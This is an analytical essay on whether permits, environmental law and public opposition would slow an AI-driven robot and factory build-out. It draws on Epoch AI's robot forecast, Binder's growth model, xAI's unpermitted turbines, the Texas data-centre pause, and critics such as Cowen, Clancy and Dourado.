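Limiting consumption could speed growth more than either. By Binder's figures, a government that held living standards down and put nearly all output into new factories, instead of a little over half, would shorten each doubling by about a year. This would save more time than waiving most permits, and it wouldn't require changing any environmental laws.

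Authoritarian states would not necessarily grow faster. In *AI 2027*, China centralises its AI effort but still falls behind for lack of chips. Private investors may also be cautious where a ruler who can waive rules overnight can close factories just as quickly. Democracies can suspend ordinary rules when they feel threatened, as the American special zones in both endings of *AI 2027* illustrate. Forethought raises the possibility that having twice a rival's economic output could be worth 30 years of technological advantage. A democratic government that believed this would be under great pressure to waive its own rules before such a gap opened.

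Binder argues that governments have listened to citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. If robots generated the revenue and did the fighting, residents who objected to a factory might have less influence, even in democracies that still held elections.

### South Korea's planned zones

South Korea is a current example of a democracy prepared to waive some rules in special zones. The Korea Times' *Lee urges earliest possible implementation of AI-related investment projects* describes a special law that the government announced in August 2026 and planned to enact that year. The law would create zones for a semiconductor cluster, "physical AI" (AI that operates machines such as robots) and AI data centres. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix have pledged 800 trillion won, about $565 billion, for the semiconductor cluster.

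The law would streamline licensing, other approvals and environmental impact assessments. It would also help the government provide electricity and water quickly, along with transport, housing and schools for workers. President Lee Jae Myung wants officials to carry out the administrative steps in parallel and to move "with the speed of lightning".

The announced plan mainly shortens permit times, though its provisions for electricity and water could also keep finished factories from standing idle. It streamlines environmental assessments rather than abolishing them, and factories would still need approvals. It includes no exemption from labour law, workplace safety rules or pollution limits, so a factory in the zone would still have to pay for filters and safety guards.

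The government has chosen a military airport in Gwangju as the site of the chip cluster, and it expects to finish moving the airport's functions elsewhere by 2028. Faster permits cannot remove this delay from the plan. In *AI 2027*, both countries' zones open and begin mass-producing robots within 2028.

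## What observed production growth shows about legal delay

Forecasters can avoid modelling law by extrapolating from products whose output has already grown quickly. The companies that made those products obtained whatever permits they needed, paid for compliance and absorbed any legal delays, so the products' growth rates already reflect legal friction. The method works only if the new product will face about as much legal friction as the old ones did.

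An observed growth rate is only a lower bound on how fast the law would let production grow. If output doubles every eight years because demand grows at that rate, the law might have permitted much faster growth.

### Epoch AI's robot forecast

Epoch AI uses this method in its April 2026 study of robot production, which covers five types of robot.

| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
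|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |

The average doubling time for robot production is about three years, with each type of robot counted equally, although companies made about 2,000 wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners, for every humanoid. Epoch AI puts little trust in the six-month doubling time for humanoids, because production started from a tiny base and most buyers want the machines for research or marketing.

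Epoch AI uses reference classes, which are past cases similar enough to guide a forecast, to estimate how much faster output could grow if robots suddenly became far more useful. All six cases in its main comparison come from wars. The last column below gives Epoch AI's growth figures as doubling times.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
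| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | none | 4.65-fold | 5 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 6 months |
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 13 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | none | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 30 months |

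The drone figure is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's own account of workshops that grew into an industry making more than two million drones a year.

In the most comparable cases, war multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Output of wheeled robots now grows about 1.22-fold a year, so a multiplier of 1.4 would raise growth to 1.7-fold a year, a doubling time of 16 months. Epoch AI's full range of doubling times is 10 to 16 months for wheeled robots, drones and arms, and 5 to 8 months for four-legged robots.

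Epoch AI then checks whether manufacturers could get the parts. The scarcest are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. The world makes about three million planetary reducers a year and a typical humanoid needs six, so current supply would cover about 500,000 humanoids a year if no other product used them. That is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025, and manufacturers would reach it in two and a half years if they kept doubling production every six months. Epoch AI considers a fourfold increase in reducer output by 2030 a reasonable minimum and thinks a surge in demand could bring a 10- to 30-fold increase.

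### What the forecast assumes about permits

The main text of Epoch AI's study doesn't mention permits. The delay it includes before new factories open covers only building the factory and setting up its production line. The forecast therefore assumes that companies either already have permits when demand surges or get them almost immediately.

This assumption matters because the forecast covers only a few years. If demand surged at the end of 2027, when humanoid output might be 200,000 a year, Epoch AI thinks 5 to 10 million a year would be plausible by the end of 2030, which would require output to double every six to eight months. If every company had to wait a year for permits, and all of this growth came a year later, output at the end of 2030 would be only about 2 to 3 million a year.

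Converting existing car plants, which already have most of their permits, would avoid much of this wait. Ford converted a plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months.

A limit on the number of approvals would probably matter less. Epoch AI calculates that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly 20 sites the size of a large Tesla plant. Several countries could approve that many within a year. The self-copying economy in Binder's calculations also needs new mines, smelters and power stations, and the number of sites keeps doubling. A robot industry can grow for years by drawing steel, electricity and workers from the rest of the economy, so its early growth is weak evidence of how quickly authorities could approve the other sites.

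### Products that the law allowed to grow

Anyone who looks for products that grew fast will mostly find products that the law allowed to grow fast. Suppose ten new products could each grow 50 per cent a year, but the law holds seven of them to 5 per cent. A forecaster who studies only the other three will conclude that 50 per cent is normal, although the average for all ten is 18.5 per cent.

Drones, phones and solar panels are familiar examples of rapid growth, and all three have a legal advantage. Phones, drones and robot arms mostly need approval for each design rather than each unit. A solar panel can leave the factory without a permit, but a solar farm needs land-use permission and usually a grid connection. Steelworks and power stations are more like solar farms, because authorities judge each site separately.

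The wartime cases have a stronger bias. As Epoch AI notes, governments at war can use their authority to redirect entire industries. American factories in the 1940s also did not need the federal air and water permits that Congress created in the 1970s. Their growth rates reflect the legal friction of that period, so they are a fair guide to how fast robot production could grow if a government made it a wartime priority, but not if companies had to build under ordinary law.

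### Nuclear power

Nuclear power shows how slowly a technology can grow under strict regulation. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for a licence to build and operate two reactors in March 2008, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission granted it in February 2012. Workers poured the first concrete for Unit 3 in March 2013, and the reactor entered commercial service in July 2023, about seven years late.

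Licensing took nearly four years, but construction took more than ten. Much of the overrun had non-legal causes. Westinghouse, the designer, had not finished the detailed design when construction began, suppliers struggled to make the prefabricated sections, and Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in 2017. Regulation also slowed construction, because builders had to document the quality of safety-related parts and sometimes redo work that fell short.

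China built the same basic design at Sanmen under its own regulator. The first reactor there took nearly nine and a half years, from April 2009 to September 2018, which suggests the untried design explains more of the delay than American law does. The comparison isn't exact, because a 2009 American rule on aircraft impacts required a stronger outer building than the Chinese version has. China has since completed reactors of its own design in about six years.

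Regulation probably explains more of an earlier slowdown in nuclear construction. American reactors that opened around 1970 typically took five to seven years to build, while those that opened in the late 1980s often took more than ten. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the regulator ordered changes to plants that were already half built, when delays are among the most expensive. But interest rates had also risen and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected, so some utilities slowed construction deliberately.

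Long construction times alone would not have stopped the industry from growing. If all capital took ten years to build and companies spent the money evenly over that time, the one-industry formula would still give a doubling time of about three years. American nuclear capacity grew far more slowly because utilities stopped ordering reactors once reactors became expensive and financially risky. A growth model leaves out this response if it treats law only as a delay and assumes companies always reinvest everything. Owners of robot factories might be more patient than utilities were, since their returns could be much higher.

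### Tesla's Shanghai factory

Forecasters often use Tesla's Shanghai car factory to show how fast construction can be. The usual figure is 168 days, but Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time* specifies that these were working days, "from permits to a finished plant". That is nearly eight months, compared with five and a half for 168 calendar days, and is in line with Epoch AI's figure for the time from groundbreaking to trial production.

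The correction hardly changes the doubling times in Binder's calculations, because two extra months of construction add only about a month to the average lag. The starting point matters more for legal friction, because the count begins once Tesla has its permits. The best-known example of fast building therefore doesn't show how long the permits took.

Tesla had help from the authorities. The factory is in Lin-gang, a development zone on the edge of Shanghai, and the Lin-gang Special Area (2026) credits the zone and the city for what it calls "Tesla speed". During 2019, local officials inspected the plant's construction and fire protection, among other things, and InsideEVs reported that they seemed to be issuing acceptance certificates in stages, which would let a company prepare part of a site for production before officials had accepted the rest.

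There is better information about the battery factory that Tesla later built in the same zone. In December 2023, Tesla announced that it intended to invest, and from then on officials gave it services that simplified the approvals. Shanghai Municipal Government's *New Tesla Shanghai energy storage factory gets go-ahead* (2024) reported in mid-May that the factory had recently received its construction permit, so permission took about five months even with this help.

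If the car factory needed a similar wait, the time from the decision to invest to the first cars was closer to 13 months than eight. Applying early could spare later factories most of that wait, but not the first factory.

### Gas turbines near Memphis

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, ran as many as 35 gas turbines at its first Memphis-area data centre for six months before it applied for air permits, according to Wittenberg (2025), in *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer*. The county health department approved 15 permanent turbines in July 2025. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and a local group appealed, but the county's air pollution board upheld the permit by six votes to one that December, the Tri-State Defender reported.

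The dispute over the second data centre, Colossus 2, continues. Its turbines are across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 the state's environmental regulator told xAI it could run them without a permit because turbines on flatbed trailers counted as mobile. The NAACP sued in April 2026, alleging that the company had installed 27 turbines between August and December 2025. The state exemption eventually covered 69 turbines.

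The US Justice Department tried to end the lawsuit, arguing that xAI's work was important to national security, but Judge Debra Brown refused in October 2026. On 30 October she also rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case, ruling that the turbines are not mobile sources of pollution (The Vanguard USA, *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*). A month later, the federal government asked the court for permission to appeal her refusal of the Justice Department's request (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*).

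The litigation has not yet stopped the turbines. In November the judge had still not decided whether to halt them while the case continues, and the state regulator said her ruling did not bind the agency. According to TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti*, the company says it will remove the temporary turbines by July 2027 and replace them with a permanent power plant. The NAACP and local groups have also appealed the permit Mississippi issued in March 2026 for 41 turbines at that plant.

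By installing turbines before the permit question was settled, xAI avoided the most expensive kind of delay, a finished data centre without electricity. If it had waited for the permanent plant, it would have had to find that power for Colossus 2 elsewhere until 2027. The court's first ruling on whether the turbines needed a permit, which was only preliminary, came about 15 months after installation began. In an economy that doubled every year, production would more than double in that time.

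The penalties may not deter a company like xAI. Mississippi also found that xAI had started building on about 30 acres in Southaven without the required water permits, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*. The company told investors that the fines could reach $6.1 million, which is about 0.03 per cent of the cost of the $20 billion data centre planned there.

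The air pollution case could cost more. The NAACP is seeking up to about €107,000 a day for each violation. At that rate, one violation lasting a year would cost about €39 million, but if the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum would be just over €1 billion.

The company in Memphis built quickly under disputed legal conditions, with support from a state regulator and the federal government. Forecasters who use its construction time as a benchmark assume that other companies will have similar support or will take the same legal risk.

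### The Texas pause

Texas had welcomed data centres, but on 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott halted approvals for new ones to connect to the state's main grid. He ordered the grid operator, ERCOT, and the state's utility commission to audit the projects first. Companies had to disclose their expected power and water use, their tax incentives, their owners, and their plans to limit noise and other effects on neighbours. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026) reported that ERCOT also postponed a study of how much power it could allocate to the first group of large projects.

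Large users had asked for 474 gigawatts of power, more than five times Texas's record demand, and data centres accounted for about 90 per cent of the requests. The state could not have supplied that much power soon under any law, so counting the whole queue would overstate what the pause delayed. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that about 300 large data centres faced possible delays.

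National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026) noted that the pause might not apply in about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, or to data centres that generated all their own power on site. The exception for on-site power encouraged companies to install gas turbines, as xAI had done. On 21 September Abbott limited this option by asking the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres too. Some construction permits still went through, so the regulator shut down its automated filing system and required paper applications.

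La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that the environmental regulator resumed its reviews in November, after ERCOT finished gathering information on how the projects would affect nearby communities. The regulator soon issued an air permit for a $24 billion SpaceX data centre. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* describes the whole audit as complete, but ERCOT planned to deliver its full findings on 10 December and discuss them with the utility commission a week later. Neither outlet reports that grid approvals have resumed.

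If they resumed after that meeting, the pause would have lasted about four and a half months, which would matter mainly for finished data centres waiting for power.

Growth figures from before August 2026 don't include the delay from Texas's pause on data centre projects, which arose partly because the industry had grown. Residents of both parties opposed data centres because they feared higher demand on the grid, pollution from gas generators and the loss of scarce water. In *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*, Jacobs also describes a broader moratorium in New York, which suggests that governments may tighten their rules at around the same time rather than independently.

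Abbott lost the governorship on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January. She has promised to stop data centre projects again until the legislature passes stricter rules.

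## Critics who expect law and institutions to set the pace

Several economists and technology researchers expect AI to speed up the economy far less than forecasts of an industrial explosion suggest, and law is one of their reasons. They differ on whether law would delay the start of rapid growth, slow it after it starts, or keep the economy growing near its historical pace of 2 or 3 per cent a year.

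These outcomes differ enormously. Suppose an industry could begin doubling its output every year from today.

| Effect of law | Output after 10 years, compared with today | Output after 20 years, compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| Growth starts ten years late | no increase | 1,000 times |
| Each doubling takes four years | 6 times | 32 times |
| Growth stays at 2.5 per cent a year | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |

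The late start looks like the worst outcome after ten years but is by far the fastest after 20, so a slow first decade would not show which critic was right.

Some people expect a late start but still expect fast growth. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil and Besiroglu said they expected advanced AI in 2045 or later but were convinced that explosive growth would follow.

### Adoption that takes decades

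Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that AI will change the economy slowly even if its abilities improve quickly. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) separates the invention of AI methods from product development, the decision to adopt products, and diffusion, the spread of adoption through society. They say diffusion may require changes to companies, social norms and laws, and they consider it slow wherever safety is critical.

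They restated the argument five months later in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They write that AI tends to speed up work that earlier technology has already made efficient, while the real bottlenecks persist "due to regulation or other external constraints". Their example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious. An AI system cannot remove such a barrier by improving its own design.

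This is an argument for a late and gradual start. In a World Bank presentation with the same title, Narayanan describes effects that unfold over decades. But he and Kapoor decline to predict what 2035 or 2045 will look like, or what will follow the period they describe, so they don't claim that law will hold growth down permanently. They also offer their view partly as advice, because they think society should keep limits on AI outside the systems themselves. They accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI becomes able to improve itself.

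Binder replies that slow adoption would at worst postpone the explosion. Nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and he considers a few years of adoption "a rounding error" next to that uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades, so his reply works only if adoption is quick. Binder thinks it will be, because AI workers would be more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or trains, and because generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet.

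The comparison with labourers is an expectation, whereas the spread of generative AI is evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute what that evidence means, because having access to a tool is different from using it. Almost a year after OpenAI released its reasoning models, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users were using one on any given day. That figure helps their case less than it seems to, because use rose dramatically once ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically. The obstacle was apparently that users had to select the model from a menu.

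All of this evidence comes from software, whereas a robot industry would grow mainly by building new plants. Electricity took decades to transform manufacturing, partly because owners had to rebuild factories designed around a central steam engine. A company that builds from scratch avoids that problem but needs permission for every site. Even if companies have to learn to use AI only once, as Binder's reply assumes, they have to wait for permission for each generation of factories, which lengthens the doubling time.

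### Many small obstacles

Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, expects growth to be slower more than he expects it to start late. In *The Great Inflection* (2023), he and Besiroglu debated whether AI that could do most or all human tasks would cause explosive growth, which they defined as at least ten times the past century's rate, sustained for a decade or more. Clancy put the chance at 10 to 20 per cent and Besiroglu at about 65 per cent.

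Clancy expects growth to pick up, but he thinks "a billion little bottlenecks" will slow AI's automation of work. These include regulation, scarce materials, missing training data, experiments that take time, and customers who prefer to deal with people. He doesn't think any one of these would prevent explosive growth, but they add up because different obstacles hold back different industries. He expects governments to update their rules eventually, but slowly, because much of the work has to go through democratic politics.

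Some of Clancy's regulatory examples matter more to an industrial explosion than others. Planning permission, environmental assessments and licences for engineers, architects and plumbers affect factories. Drug trials, rules that make carmakers sell through dealers, and licences for doctors, lawyers and beauticians hardly affect them. Binder therefore answers much of Clancy's list by pointing out that the machine-building loop doesn't need doctors or lawyers.

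That reply rests on data showing that construction, machinery and primary metals make up 43 per cent of output in the fastest-growing economy Binder calculates. But the same data strengthen Clancy's point about planning permission, because construction's share of output grows from about a twentieth to a fifth.

Besiroglu mainly replies that AI could raise output so much that people would have powerful incentives to remove or bypass the rules. He also suggests that AI could weaken the opposition, because workers would lose influence as their labour lost value, governments could automate the suppression of protests, and people who profited from AI could shape regulation.

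Clancy called many of Besiroglu's rebuttals speculative. He also pointed out that the political ones assume very powerful AI. If the other bottlenecks kept AI from becoming that powerful, governments would have less incentive to relax the rules. Besiroglu conceded that it was hard to be confident about regulation either way, and he ended the debate by recommending a probability between 25 and 75 per cent.

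Events since then give Besiroglu some support. South Korea's government plans to streamline permits for AI industries, and the US Justice Department has intervened on xAI's side in the Mississippi lawsuit. These cases show that governments will bend rules for an industry they consider strategic, though neither involves removing rules as broadly as an annual doubling might require.

A longer historical record supports Clancy. American companies automated a great deal of work during the 20th century, and rising wages gave them a growing incentive to automate the rest, yet growth stayed at about 2 per cent. Besiroglu answers that earlier machines took over small parts of production, while AI could take over many tasks at once. The record is good evidence about partial automation, but it includes no economy that could manufacture its own workers.

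### Industries that need permission to build

Dourado, in *Heretical thoughts on AI* (2023), comes closest to claiming that law will hold growth near its historical pace. Eli Dourado, an economist, considers four large American industries and asks what holds each of them back:

- In housing, land use policy is the biggest driver of costs in major cities, and he doubts that AI can change local politics.
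- In energy, anyone who wants to build a power plant, pipeline, transmission line or mine faces years of delay, public opposition and lawsuits.
- In transport, the government had banned supersonic flight over land for 50 years and opposed smaller crews on freight trains.
- In health, the cost of a clinical trial has risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, though he blames most of the increase on dysfunction within the industry.

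Dourado contrasts these with the media, which need no environmental impact statements. He is sure that AI will disrupt the media, but they make up only about 2 per cent of the world economy. He expects economic stagnation to continue, however good AI becomes, unless governments reform land use, permitting and clinical trials.

By stagnation he means slow growth in productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. His disagreement with Binder is therefore smaller than it looks, because Binder assumes that technology doesn't improve at all. Once Binder's economy was fully automated, its productivity would stay flat while its output doubled every year. They still disagree about whether anyone would get permission to build the power stations.

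Every factory needs energy, so Binder cannot set it aside as he does medicine. Of the critics' arguments, Dourado's list of energy projects therefore applies most directly to an industrial explosion. Housing and health matter much less, though land use rules can stop factories as well as housing.

In a LessWrong discussion of Eli Dourado's essay *Heretical Thoughts on AI*, one commenter argued that the semiconductor industry could speed up growth by itself, even if the industries on Dourado's list stagnated. It would become the main driver of faster growth around 2040 if it grew by 30 per cent a year, or around 2030 if it grew by 100 per cent a year. These dates are calculated from assumed growth rates. The commenter accepted that energy use would also have to rise, which leads back to the problem Dourado raised, but thought that solar panels and batteries were improving well.

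Housing is a useful test of the argument that large gains will change political incentives. In expensive cities, the gains from building more homes have been large for decades, yet many restrictions on building remain. Existing residents have to live with the disruption from construction, while many of the people who would move in cannot vote there yet. A robot factory would face the same problem if its profits went to distant shareholders. Homebuilders have responded partly by building more in permissive states such as Texas, which fits Binder's argument that production moves wherever the law allows it.

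Governments can also repeal rules after decades. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to repeal its 1973 ban on supersonic flight over land.

### Half a percentage point

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, also expects growth to stay near its historical pace, but law is a smaller part of his argument. Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, guesses that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) reproduces the description of a recent talk in which he gave much the same estimate, a rise from about 2 per cent to about 2.5 per cent. At 2.5 per cent, the economy would double every 28 years instead of every 35.

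Drug approval is his main legal example. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, patients would still have to wait for the Food and Drug Administration to approve the drugs. He writes that many bottlenecks are regulatory, but others, such as energy shortages and employees who hate AI, are not. *The Economist* quoted a similar list from him, which Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025) reprints. That list adds "human stupidity", a lack of data and sluggish institutions.

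In an interview with Patel published in January 2025, Cowen said he was not sure that doubling the world's population would noticeably change the growth rate. Someone with that view would probably doubt an industrial explosion even if every permit were granted automatically.

Cowen gives more weight to the mix of industries. He estimates that government, health care, education and non-profit organisations make up about half of the American economy, and expects organisations in these sectors that fail to use AI to survive for some 30 years. As other goods become cheap, people spend a larger share of their income on these slow industries, a pattern economists call cost disease. Clancy similarly argues that industries with explosive progress may end up as a small share of gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces. If machine-building doubled every year but fell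 to 1 per cent of spending, it would add only about one percentage point to GDP growth.

Binder agrees that cost disease is real, but he forecasts physical output rather than GDP because he considers physical output a better guide to military power and material abundance. For a while, Cowen's view of GDP and Binder's view of output, such as steel, could both be correct.

They could not both be right if owners reinvested as much as Binder expects. A self-copying industry sells mostly to other factories. If half the economy's income went into new factories, the industries that build them would receive half of all spending, so their share could not shrink to 1 per cent. Cost disease therefore limits growth only if people spend most of their income on other things.

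Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, gives institutions a larger role than Clancy and Dourado do. He warns that AI may not make growth take off without appropriate measures, including competition policy and changes to political institutions. Clancy and Dourado worry about rules that stay in force too long, while Carvalho thinks growth may require new ones.

### Growth theory and one paragraph on law

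The economist Samuel Hammond's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) reviews the work of Davidson, Erdil and Besiroglu, and is almost entirely about growth theory and consumer demand. Hammond argues that the models predict explosive growth only because they assume that extra capital, AI workers and research will not have strongly diminishing returns. He expects AI to produce a temporary burst of faster growth, and finds it hard to imagine growth of 30 per cent a year lasting.

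Hammond also argues that if owners spent all their income on building more capital, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. He compares the result to China's empty housing developments.

Some of this criticism doesn't apply to Binder, who assumes no research and doesn't need increasing returns. In his model, doubling every input doubles output. The question about buyers does apply. Binder answers that giving everyone a wealthy American's standard of living would take more than ten times today's physical output, which leaves room for at least three doublings. Poor people would need income to buy those goods, however. He also expects countries and companies to keep reinvesting to stay competitive.

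Hammond gives law and institutions one paragraph near the end, where he writes that present institutions could not survive even a fraction of the growth in these forecasts. In his view, anyone who expects growth to break through regulation is implicitly predicting "massive property rights violations" and a change of regime. He doesn't say whether growth or regulation would prevail. The special zones in *AI 2027* lead to something like the change he describes, since the robot economy eventually takes over land where people live.

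His warning seems too strong for the early years. Epoch AI estimates that factories making ten million humanoid robots a year would fit on about 20 large sites, and companies could buy that much land from willing sellers. The warning is more plausible after several doublings, when mines, power lines and factories would need land that many owners didn't want to sell.

### Legal delay compared with physical limits

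Binder argues that objections to explosive growth miss the point unless they address the production data. He cites the admiral who assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. But physics determined only whether a bomb could work, and governments decided how many to build. When Vasco Grilo reposted Moorhouse's summary, he similarly distinguished whether an industrial explosion is possible from whether it is likely.

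The legal wait for a single project can easily be longer than construction. A full federal environmental review may take two years, while the fastest builders finish a factory in less than one. But if a company has committed only a twentieth of the cost when it applies, a two-year wait ties up about as much capital as a five-week delay after the full cost has been committed. By the same measure, a year of construction ties up about as much as a six-month delay. Legal delays therefore tie up more capital than construction mainly when they stop a plant that is half built or finished.

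Physical limits also seem to matter more for the first doubling, unless legal delays are long. In Binder's transition model, electricity output takes about four years to double if new capital takes half a year to start work. If companies could not apply for permits until the robots existed, and then applied for every site at once, a two-year review would lengthen the first doubling to about six years, a third of it due to law. Delays after companies have spent the money add more time. If the trend in Binder's results continued, about 16 months of such delay would lengthen the first doubling from four years to about eight.

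In the long run, a two-year planning wait adds about six weeks to a doubling time of ten and a half months. The physical delays in Binder's fast scenario add about the same.

The one-industry formula also gives the length of legal wait needed to produce the growth rates that critics expect. The table assumes that the economy would grow at a continuous rate of 0.79 without a wait, and that owners reinvest everything and have already committed all the capital when the wait begins.

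| Yearly growth | Wait needed if nothing wears out | Wait needed if a tenth of capital wears out each year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent, the usual threshold for explosive growth | 4 years | 3 years |
| 20 per cent, Clancy and Besiroglu's threshold | 8 years | 6 years |
| 10 per cent, China's rate during its fastest decades | 22 years | 16 years |
| 2.5 per cent, Cowen's estimate | 140 years | 80 years |

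Delay could plausibly bring growth below the explosive threshold, at least in a country where lawsuits and missing grid connections regularly kept finished plants idle for several years, but it could not plausibly bring growth down to 2.5 per cent.

A critic who expects growth that slow needs another mechanism. Authorities could limit how much new capacity they approve each year and raise the limit only slowly, or they could ban something that every factory needs. Clancy's view that rules change at the pace of democratic politics could support such a forecast if approvals also grew at that pace, and law would then matter far more than physical limits.

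Low investment would also be enough to keep growth slow. In the same simple economy, if a tenth of capital wore out each year and owners reinvested only about a seventh of output, growth would be roughly 2.5 per cent even with no legal wait. Cowen and Hammond's doubts about spending and demand are therefore a bigger problem for the forecasts than any realistic permit time.

### Opposition that grows with the build-out

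Cowen told Patel that once AI starts changing what the world looks like, "there will be much more opposition". He was thinking of people who can see the benefits but who grew up in a different kind of world and prepared their children for it. He expected a massive fight and would not predict who would win.

As factories, power lines and mines multiply, other governments may react as Texas did when it paused approvals for data centres. A forecaster who only adds a fixed delay to a growth model does not account for this possibility.

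Binder's description of the early years suggests why voters might object. Investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise at first. Electricity output would take about four years to double, so Americans would elect a president and vote in two congressional elections before the economy could make many more goods for them. Binder also thinks more people might work in factories during the boom, which would give some voters a reason to support it.

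A simple formula shows how such a reaction differs from a delay. Suppose opponents block a larger share of projects as industry grows faster, and would block every project if growth reached a rate *m*. If industry would grow at rate *r* without opposition, its actual growth rate *g* is

*g* = *r*(1 − *g*/*m*), which gives *g* = *rm*/(*r* + *m*)

If *m* is 0.2 and *r* is 0.79, industry grows at 0.16 a year and doubles every 4.3 years. Raising *r* to 2, the top of Binder's range for better production methods, shortens the doubling time only to 3.8 years, because faster growth provokes more opposition. If people tolerate much faster change and *m* is 2, the doubling time is 1.2 years when *r* is 0.79 and eight months when *r* is 2.

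Nobody has measured *m*, and it probably varies a great deal between countries. Opposition can grow with an industry, as it did with data centres, but they were a small part of the economy, so they are weak evidence of how people would react if all of heavy industry doubled in a year or two. Governments can also respond to growth by easing rules, as South Korea plans to do by streamlining permits.

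Opposition also takes time to have an effect. If a legislature needed two years to pass a law against an industry that doubled every year, the industry would be four times as large by the time the law passed. It would have more money for lobbying, and more investors and suppliers would depend on it. Besiroglu's expectation that the winners will shape the rules is therefore more plausible if growth starts before opponents organise. But a governor can act much faster by executive order, as Abbott did in Texas.

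Companies could try to avoid public opposition by building where few people live. Besiroglu suggests this for data centres, partly because it would reduce the risk of sabotage. Remote sites would be harder to use for heavy industry, because the railways and power lines serving a factory there still have to cross other people's land.
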